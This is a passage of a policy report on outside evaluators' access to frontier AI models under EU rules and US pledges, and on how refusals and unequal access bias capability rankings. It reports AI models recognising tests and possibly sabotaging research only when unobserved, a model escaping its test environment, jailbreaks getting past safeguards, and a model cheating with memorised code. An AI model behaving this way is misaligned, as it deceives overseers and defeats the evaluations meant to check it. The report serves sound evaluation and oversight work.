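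The Code requires enough time to design or adapt the tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. It gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods. NPR reported that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test GPT-6 Astra, and that SecureBio narrowed the scope of its assessment but ended up with four. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice.

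The 20 days are an example, not a minimum, so four days didn't necessarily break the Code. But OpenAI would need a good explanation of why a fifth of that time was enough for a model as capable as Astra.

Signatories must also provide enough computing power for long runs and repeats, and engineering help to find bugs or refusals that artificially lower the scores. They can't store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the evaluator's express permission. This covers one of AISI's 2024 requests, that companies not log its test questions.

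An "independent external" evaluator must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or in its management, and must reach its conclusions free from the developer's control. These conditions are harder to apply to the consulting firm Accenture, whose staff work inside Anthropic as evaluators. NPR reported that Accenture already had a business relationship with a different part of Anthropic, to promote companies' use of Anthropic's AI tools. That gives Accenture an interest in Anthropic's success, but the amount of money involved would determine whether Accenture is financially dependent on Anthropic.

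The Code contains no explicit right to publish the results of tests done before release. Developers have to include any available reports from outside evaluators in what they send to the AI Office, while respecting confidentiality and leaving the evaluators in control of publication. They also have to describe the access and resources they provided, or have the evaluators do so, which means the AI Office can learn how a test was limited even if the public can't.

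### Researchers' access after release

Once a model is on the market, signatories have to give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to:

- the most capable version on the market, with its chain of thought if available
- the corresponding version with the fewest safety mitigations, also with its chain of thought if available

The exception for similarly safe models applies here too. Developers can provide this access through an API, on their own premises, on hardware they supply, or by releasing the weights.

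Researchers can apply for access, but no individual has a right to be accepted. The developer has to publish its selection criteria, which can be stricter for the helpful-only version, which has fewer safeguards. A small research group may therefore get free use of the released model but not the helpful-only one. The Code's provisions to help small companies cover only developers, so small testing organisations get no special treatment.

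Signatories also promise not to retaliate legally or technically against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. To keep this protection, evaluators must not:

- intentionally disrupt the service, unless the developer expressly permits it
- intentionally obtain or use confidential user data unlawfully
- intentionally use their access for activities that seriously endanger the public
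- threaten anyone with their findings
- ignore the developer's published procedure for reporting vulnerabilities

That procedure can't let the developer delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is "exceptionally necessary", for example because publication would materially increase systemic risk. The exception is sensible for a working jailbreak that helps people make biological weapons. A developer could also try to use it for a finding that is merely embarrassing, although the Code's wording gives little support for that.

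The promise resembles the legal and technical safe harbours that Longpre and colleagues had proposed. It is unclear whether it protects an ordinary customer who tests a model without applying first, because the text refers to "the independent external evaluators", which most naturally means those the developer has selected.

### The Commission's power to test models itself

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). If a developer answers a request for information insufficiently, the office can evaluate the model under Article 92 of the AI Act, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Article 92 allows the Commission to request access to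 the model through an API or other technical means, including source code, and to appoint independent experts to test it. A developer that obstructs an evaluation risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its global annual turnover.

A Commission spokesman said at a press briefing in September that in extreme cases the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

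These powers belong to the Commission. An outside testing group benefits only if the Commission appoints it, and Article 92 doesn't give it the right to publish its findings.

It is also doubtful whether the Commission can use the powers before a model's release. Stan (2026) wrote in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can, but a Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said the rules would not apply during the testing phase. The official made an exception for a model that escapes its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

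Even that exception is disputed. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing under real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reported that experts therefore doubted the Act covered the summer's incidents. The official's argument is reasonable where a test harmed outsiders, but it wouldn't justify demanding an unreleased model for a routine test.

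The Commission has so far relied on requests for information. Its AI Office sent the first formal ones in August 2026. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq gives 29 August. One set covered safety, security and independent external evaluations. All the companies replied, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, and in November the office was still analysing the answers.

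On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about the summer's incidents. It asked how many there had been, what had happened in Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed. Virkkunen said the Commission had sometimes learned of incidents from the press. She told reporters that requests for information always come first, and that investigations could follow. The office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, which it would need to run its own evaluations.

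### A standard for evaluators and agreements with governments

AEF-1 is a voluntary standard for evaluators and doesn't bind the developers they work with. One of its minimum conditions, quoted by Charnock and colleagues, is "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated".

Which kind of access is sufficient depends on whether the tester is measuring the safeguards or the model's capability. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither AEF-1 nor the EU Code describes concretely when each kind of access is necessary.

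AEF-1 also states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, the same figure as in the Code. It includes questions about test conditions and conflicts of interest. SecureBio disclosed in its answers that it had four days with Astra, so in that case the standard led to disclosure of a short test but didn't prevent it.

A tester could refuse to work under such conditions, but the developer might then choose a less demanding one. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

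Government institutes also depend on developers' consent. In August 2024, the US institute now called CAISI announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after their release. The UK's AISI also tests models under voluntary arrangements. Under these arrangements, both institutes have had early access that few others get, but the amount of time has varied. AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic declined to provide Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release.

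### Audits in US law and the White House accord

US proposals often refer to audits, which may or may not include tests of a model. An auditor could check whether a company followed its own safety policy by reading records and interviewing staff, without testing the model. Brundage and colleagues favour a much broader audit, in which outsiders verify the company's safety claims and evaluate both its models and its practices.

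One proposal defines four levels of assurance for audits. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them. The first level matches the best current practice. The second requires more non-public information, and the proposal recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It describes the two highest levels as not yet feasible. If a law requires "an audit" without specifying access, companies could comply with very different amounts of evidence.

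In the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. As NPR reported it, the pledge concerns company practices, so a signatory might satisfy it with a review of procedures alone. OpenAI went further in November, when it gave outside assessors access and presented this as part of its commitments under the accord.

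No US law required outside evaluation of models when NPR reported on the accord. Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits, but only from 2028. An annual audit can't replace a test before each release, because a developer may release several models in a year, as Anthropic did in 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

California legislators have proposed rules for organisations that would check AI models. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have given developers some protection in lawsuits if they chose to be certified by state-approved private bodies. AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors. A register could help a developer find a qualified auditor, but it wouldn't oblige the developer to give the auditor access to a model.

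The table compares the EU rules with the accord's pledge on outside auditors. "Required" under the Code means required of companies that have signed it.

| | Pre-release access | Helpful-only access | Minimum time | Publication right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, tests before release | Required, with two exceptions | Required if the version exists, on the stricter reading | Encouraged: at least 20 business days for most tests | Absent |
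| EU Code, research after release | Absent | Required for selected evaluators, if the version exists | Absent | Required, usually within 30 business days |
| Commission evaluations under the AI Act | Absent during normal testing, according to a Commission official | Absent: Article 92 doesn't name it | Absent | Absent |
| White House accord, pledge on auditors | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

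## What comparisons across developers can claim

None of these rules requires all developers to give testers the same access. A table comparing models from several companies can therefore mix scores from public endpoints with scores from versions without filters, and can rank a less capable model above a more capable one.

### How refusals can reverse a ranking

Suppose two models take a test of 1,000 questions that counts refusals as wrong answers.

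| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 52% | 65% |
| Refused | 30% | 5% |
| Correct, among questions answered | 74% | 68% |
| Possible score without refusals | 52% to 82% | 65% to 70% |

Model B is the better product for these questions because it gives customers more correct answers, but the results don't show which model is more capable. A is ahead if it could have correctly answered more than 180 of the 300 questions it refused, and behind if it could have answered fewer than 130. Between those numbers, the order depends on how many of its 50 refused questions B could have answered correctly. Scoring only the answered questions puts A ahead, but using that score to compare capability assumes that the refused questions were no harder than the rest.

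The data settle the order of capability only when the two ranges don't overlap. If the lower-scoring model has a score of *a*₁ and refused a share *r*₁ of the questions, and the other model has a score of *a*₂, the condition is:

*a*₂ > *a*₁ + *r*₁

The higher-scoring model is more capable on a test only if its lead is larger than the share of questions that the lower-scoring model refused. The leader's own refusals don't matter, because answering those questions could only raise its score. In the example, B leads by 13 points and A refused 30% of the questions, so either model could be the more capable one. If A had refused only 10%, B would be more capable on this test. For models with fallback, a tester can apply the same condition by counting every rerouted question as a refusal.

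The ranges also need a margin for chance. With 1,000 questions, B's 13-point lead as a product is far too large to be due to chance. With 100 questions, two equally good products would differ by at least that much about 6% of the time.

It is hard to rank models on a leaderboard when they often refuse. If five models score 50%, 55%, 60%, 65% and 75%, and each refused 20% of the questions, the scores show only that the top model is more capable than the bottom one. In the other nine of the ten possible pairings, the lower-scoring model could have matched or beaten the higher-scoring one had it answered the questions it refused.

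Even a very large lead on a benchmark may not show that one model is more capable than another. On GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, Claude Fable 5 scored 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports a score of 91.4% for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 leads by almost 36 points, but Fable 5's safeguards stopped at least 37.6% of the questions. Because of those stopped questions, and because the scores come from different testers, they don't show which model is better at science.

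### Three ways to design a comparison

| Design | Question it answers | Bias if read as a ranking of capability |
|---|---|---|
| Public endpoints for every model | Which product gives customers the most correct answers? | Against models with stricter safeguards |
| The deepest access available for each model | What is the most that testers have got each model to do? | Towards models whose developers gave more access |
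| Equal special access for every model | Which model does best under the same special conditions? | Towards models that suit those conditions |

Testing public endpoints is the easiest design for other people to repeat, since anyone can buy the access.

To judge how dangerous each model would be without its safeguards, testers should use the deepest access they can get to it, because a test score shows only the minimum a model can do and deeper access can reveal more. But scores obtained with different levels of access are a poor basis for ranking developers. A developer that supplies a helpful-only version will tend to look worse on dangerous capabilities than a rival that supplies only its public product. Testers can also find more signs of deception in a model whose reasoning they can read. If regulators or customers acted on such a ranking, developers would have a reason to give testers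 less access.

Testers come closest to a fair ranking of capability when every developer gives them the same special access. But they must then either accept only as much access as the least willing developer will give or leave that developer out. METR's Frontier Risk Report on four companies came close to this design, although METR tried not to invite comparisons between them.

Nominally equal access can also have unequal effects. Two developers may build their helpful-only models differently, and shared settings may suit one model better than another. CAISI ran its agent tests with the same standard agent software. For its mathematics tests, it used a prompt recommended by Z.ai, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. A tester has to choose between giving every model identical settings, which can disadvantage a model that needs a different prompt, and looking for the best settings for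 each model, which favours whichever model the tester knows best.

### Estimating a correction

Sometimes a tester has results with and without safeguards for a few models, but only public API results for the others. The tester could use the models with both results to estimate how much safeguards lowered the other models' scores.

One way is to find out how often the models correctly answer the refused questions once their safeguards are off. If that share is *q*, then:

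estimated capability = *a* + *q* × *r*

For the two models in the example, this gives 52 + 30*q* for A and 65 + 5*q* for B, which are equal when *q* is 52%. The correction puts A ahead if the models with both results would have answered more than 52% of their refused questions correctly, and leaves B ahead if they would have answered fewer.

The results for Claude Fable 5.1 with fallback show how much *q* might vary. The success rates on its rerouted tasks aren't true values of *q*, because a substitute did some of the work, but they can serve as rough stand-ins:

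| *q* taken from | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (69.6%) | 73% | 68% |
| SRE Bench (16.4%) | 57% | 66% |

The correction reverses the ranking with one value and confirms it with the other, so a tester shouldn't take *q* from a different benchmark.

The share of refused questions that a model would have answered correctly, *q*, may differ between developers even on the same benchmark, because their filters may block questions of different difficulty. More capable models would also have answered more of their refused questions correctly, so using one *q* for every model understates the scores of the best ones. The models with results both with and without safeguards come from developers that agreed to provide them, and those developers' safeguards may not be typical.

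The correction is most believable when the models come from the same developer, use the same filters and are tested on the same benchmark. A tester who has scores with and without safeguards for several models can check the correction by leaving out one model, predicting its score without safeguards from the others, and comparing the prediction with the real score. If the predictions are off by 10 points, the correction is too imprecise to establish a 5-point difference between models.

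The two results also have to measure the same thing. CAISI tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their filters off on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. It also ran ten of the tasks on the public versions, but there it reported how many messages each model completed before it began to refuse or its safeguards blocked it, not how well it did, so these results can't give a value of *q*.

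### AISI's study of four models

Unequal access to reasoning causes a different problem for comparisons across developers. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5 and three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5) would sabotage AI safety research. They had access to the full reasoning of the Anthropic models but not of GPT-5.

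Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company. Sonnet 4.5, acting as the evaluator, wrote the user's messages and simulated the results of the model's commands. In some tasks, the research was meant to change the model under test, for example by making it less inclined to preserve itself. An AI grader then looked for sabotage, and people checked some of the transcripts it flagged.

| Measure | Anthropic models | GPT-5 | Does the comparison with GPT-5 hold? |
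|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed sabotage | None | None | For visible actions, but not for intentions |
| Refusals | Frequent for the Opus 4.5 snapshot and Sonnet 4.5, much rarer for Opus 4.1 | Very rare or none | Yes, on these tasks |
| Conversations that mention a possible test | Opus 4.5 snapshot: 12.7% without reasoning, 17.1% with it. Sonnet 4.5: 26.5% and 36.3% | 0% | No |
| Ability to recognise a test when asked | Similar for the Opus 4.5 snapshot and Sonnet 4.5 | No result | No |

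GPT-5 scored 0% for mentioning tests, but it could have considered the possibility of a test in its hidden reasoning without changing that score. Souly and colleagues warn that they couldn't see this reasoning and that GPT-5 writes less text than the other models when it uses tools.

A fairer comparison would count only what each model wrote outside its reasoning. The Anthropic models' results with reasoning off come close to this, and Sonnet 4.5 still mentioned tests in 26.5% of conversations. This supports the claim that GPT-5 mentions tests less often in its visible text. It doesn't show that GPT-5 notices tests less often, because GPT-5 could also mention them in its hidden reasoning, which Sonnet 4.5 couldn't do with reasoning off.

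The comparison between the Opus 4.5 snapshot and Sonnet 4.5 is much sounder, because the testers had the same access to both. The snapshot mentioned tests less than half as often as Sonnet 4.5, with or without reasoning. This difference in what the models wrote doesn't show that the snapshot was worse at recognising tests. When the testers asked both models directly to tell sabotage tests from real work, the snapshot did 2 to 3 percentage points better in some settings, so it may have been just as good at noticing tests.

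Hidden reasoning affects the refusal results less, because a refusal appears in the answer. GPT-5 refused less than Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 snapshot. But Souly and colleagues designed the safety research tasks to bring out unusual behaviour, based on their experience with Sonnet 4.5 and an earlier checkpoint of Opus 4.5. They also built the software to imitate Anthropic's Claude Code. Tasks based on GPT-5's unusual behaviour might have produced a different ranking.

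The testers could also explain the Anthropic models' refusals better because they could read those models' reasoning. The Opus 4.5 snapshot's reasoning sometimes included the possibility of refusing, followed by a conclusion that this was overthinking the request, and the snapshot then did the work. GPT-5's reasoning may have included similar passages, but the testers couldn't see it.

The reviewers found no sabotage in the visible actions of any of the four models, but this is weaker evidence about GPT-5, because they did not have its reasoning to help them tell a mistake from sabotage. The evidence about the Anthropic models is limited too, since a model might sabotage research only when it is confident that nobody will catch it.

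The testers also checked whether their simulations looked real. On ordinary coding work, even the best model could tell the simulations from records of real use only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They left GPT-5 out of this check, so it might have found the simulations obviously fake, which would make its good behaviour less informative.

### Open-weight against closed models

Anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, but only the developer can remove all of them from a closed one. The right comparison between the two kinds depends on the question:

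| Question | Version of the open model | Version of the closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Which is more capable? | Refusals removed | Filters and refusals removed |
| Which is more useful to an ordinary customer? | As the customer's chosen host serves it | Public endpoint |
| Which gives an attacker more help today? | Refusals removed | Public endpoint, including any known ways past its safeguards |

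A closed model can be much more capable than an open one and still give an attacker less help. Comparing the two through public endpoints would not show how easily an attacker can modify the open model.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates that leading open-weight models match closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The estimated lag was 6 to 10 months for open models released from January to September 2025.

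The estimate comes from two kinds of test. In the first, AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short cyber tasks. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February. The second was The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the simulated attack weaker evidence because AISI had fewer tests of this kind. AISI also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going.

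Safeguards hardly affected the open models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, sometimes refused, but AISI got round this by repeating the request a few times. AISI doesn't state which safeguards were active on the closed models. It turned off the cyber classifiers in its later tests of GPT-6 Astra, and may have done the same in this comparison.

Refusals by closed models would make open models look less far behind than they are. Suppose the best closed models improve by 5 points a month on a test, and filters take 10 points off each of their scores. An open model would then appear to match a closed model released two months later than its true equal, so its delay would look two months shorter than it was.

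On the other hand, AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it didn't try techniques that might have improved their scores.

### What CAISI's tests of Chinese models add

CAISI gives the clearest account of access conditions in its July 2026 report on GLM-5.2. It downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, using a compressed version that seemed to be the one Z.ai serves. It reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud APIs. For the capability tests, it used versions of Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their filters off. It left every model's refusal training in place.

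On ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. If GPT-5.5's refusal training stopped it from completing some tasks, its true lead was larger. GLM-5.2's refusals probably can't explain the gap, since it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI used to test safeguards.

CAISI tested the safeguards separately, using the publicly available versions of the US models. GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose but helped with attack development when the request didn't mention one. An attacker may therefore get more help from GLM-5.2 than from the public version of GPT-5.5, even though GLM-5.2 scored lower.

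CAISI's estimate of the delay is less clear than its comparison with GPT-5.5. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber skills to be similar to those of Opus 4.6, which agrees with AISI's result on short tasks. But CAISI doesn't list Opus 4.6 among the models whose filters were off for the capability tests.

CAISI had published less about access in some earlier evaluations. Its December 2025 page on Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives the models' scores but not their safeguard settings. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, CAISI reported 40.0% for Kimi K2 Thinking, 46.9% for Claude Opus 4 and 73.5% for GPT-5. Under the overlap condition, Kimi's rank relative to Opus 4 would be uncertain if Kimi had refused 7% of the tasks, while its rank relative to GPT-5 would be uncertain only if it had refused more than a third.

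A bias can also strengthen a result if it works against the model that scored higher. In September 2025, CAISI found that the best US model it tested solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. If refusals affected the capability tests, they probably lowered the US scores more, so they can't explain the US lead.

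The choice of benchmarks can matter more than access. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about level with US models released two months earlier. In May 2026, CAISI estimated the gap at about eight months, using tests that included some unpublished ones. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it is unlikely to have picked the tests where DeepSeek did badly. But it ran V4 Pro on only some of the tasks in its one cyber benchmark and estimated the full score from those.

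*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, from July 2026, covers a newer Moonshot model that the institutes tested before its weights were public. Because of how K3 was hosted, they ran only selected tests. The US models used for comparison had their filters off. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best US models reached 28.5. The institutes found that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks, so refusals probably don't explain the difference.

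In one report, K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. In CAISI's own report that month, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on the same benchmark, so a lead of two or three points between models in separate reports means little. K3's eight-point lead is more convincing because both scores come from the same report. TechInformed reported that Moonshot has since released K3's weights, so testers can now run the evaluations they had to leave out.

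### Newer estimates and other sources of bias

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry uses Epoch AI's cyber index to place it level with the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. On general ability, Epoch AI estimates that open models have been an average of four months behind since January. These figures don't conflict with AISI's or CAISI's because they cover different models and skills, so any claim about how far behind open models are has to specify the skill.

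A single benchmark can show a shorter delay between developers than an index does. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic found GLM-5.3 did almost as well on ExploitBench as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced about four months before GLM-5.3's release.

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report for Anthropic that simple techniques usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards but failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic had the unusual advantage of access to both models' weights, but it also had an interest in the result because GLM-5.3 competes with its products. Outsiders can check the GLM-5.3 result by downloading the model. They can also attack the public Claude models if Anthropic permits it, but they can't separate the effect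 of Claude's filters from that of its refusal training. The result supports a comparison of the products, but not a claim about which company trains its models to refuse more reliably.

Even when testers have equal access to every model, differences in what the models have memorised can bias a comparison. The testing company Irregular also evaluated GLM-5.3, which didn't refuse the tasks. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reported that code the model had memorised contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. An equally skilled model that hadn't memorised the code could have scored much lower.

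### What a comparative report should disclose

Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state their assumptions and the conditions under which they remain valid, and that auditors withdraw them when a key assumption no longer holds. For a comparison of models, this means giving the following details for each one:

- the exact version, who hosted it and whether the host compressed the weights
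- which filters were on, whether refusal training was in place, and whether fallback could bring in another model
- the system prompt and any special status of the tester's account
- whether the tester saw full reasoning, a summary or only answers
- the reasoning effort, agent software, number of attempts and limit on tokens or money
- the number of refusals, rerouted tasks, runs stopped by a monitor and attempts discarded for cheating, each counted separately
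- the test dates and any technical help from the developer
- whether the tester chose the benchmarks before seeing results, and whether the model could have seen the questions in training
- who paid, who could review or redact the report, and which developers declined to take part

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is a good example to follow for the technical items, although counts of refusals in the capability tests would make it more useful. Reports should put public and special-access scores in separate columns. If a developer gave no special access, the tester should leave the special-access cell empty rather than fill it with the public score.

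AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers only OpenAI models, though AISI says it expects to test other companies' models later. These results can't support a claim that OpenAI leads its competitors at hacking. The table below pairs that claim and several others with wording that fits the same evidence.

| Too strong | Supported by the evidence |
|---|---|
| Model B is more capable than Model A. | B gave more correct answers through its public endpoint. A refused too many questions to show which is more capable. |
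| GPT-5 doesn't notice when it is being tested. | GPT-5 never mentioned a test in the text that AISI could see, which excluded its reasoning. |
| None of the four models would sabotage safety research. | AISI found no confirmed sabotage in its simulations, and could check the reasoning of three of the models. |
| Open-weight AI is 4 to 7 months behind. | On AISI's cyber tests, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. AISI doesn't state the closed models' safeguard settings. |
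| GLM-5.2 is less dangerous than GPT-5.5 because it scored lower. | GLM-5.2 scored lower on attack development than GPT-5.5 did with its filters off, but anyone can download GLM-5.2 and remove its refusals. |
| OpenAI's models are the best at hacking. | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy with their cyber safeguards off. AISI has published no results on it for other developers' models. |
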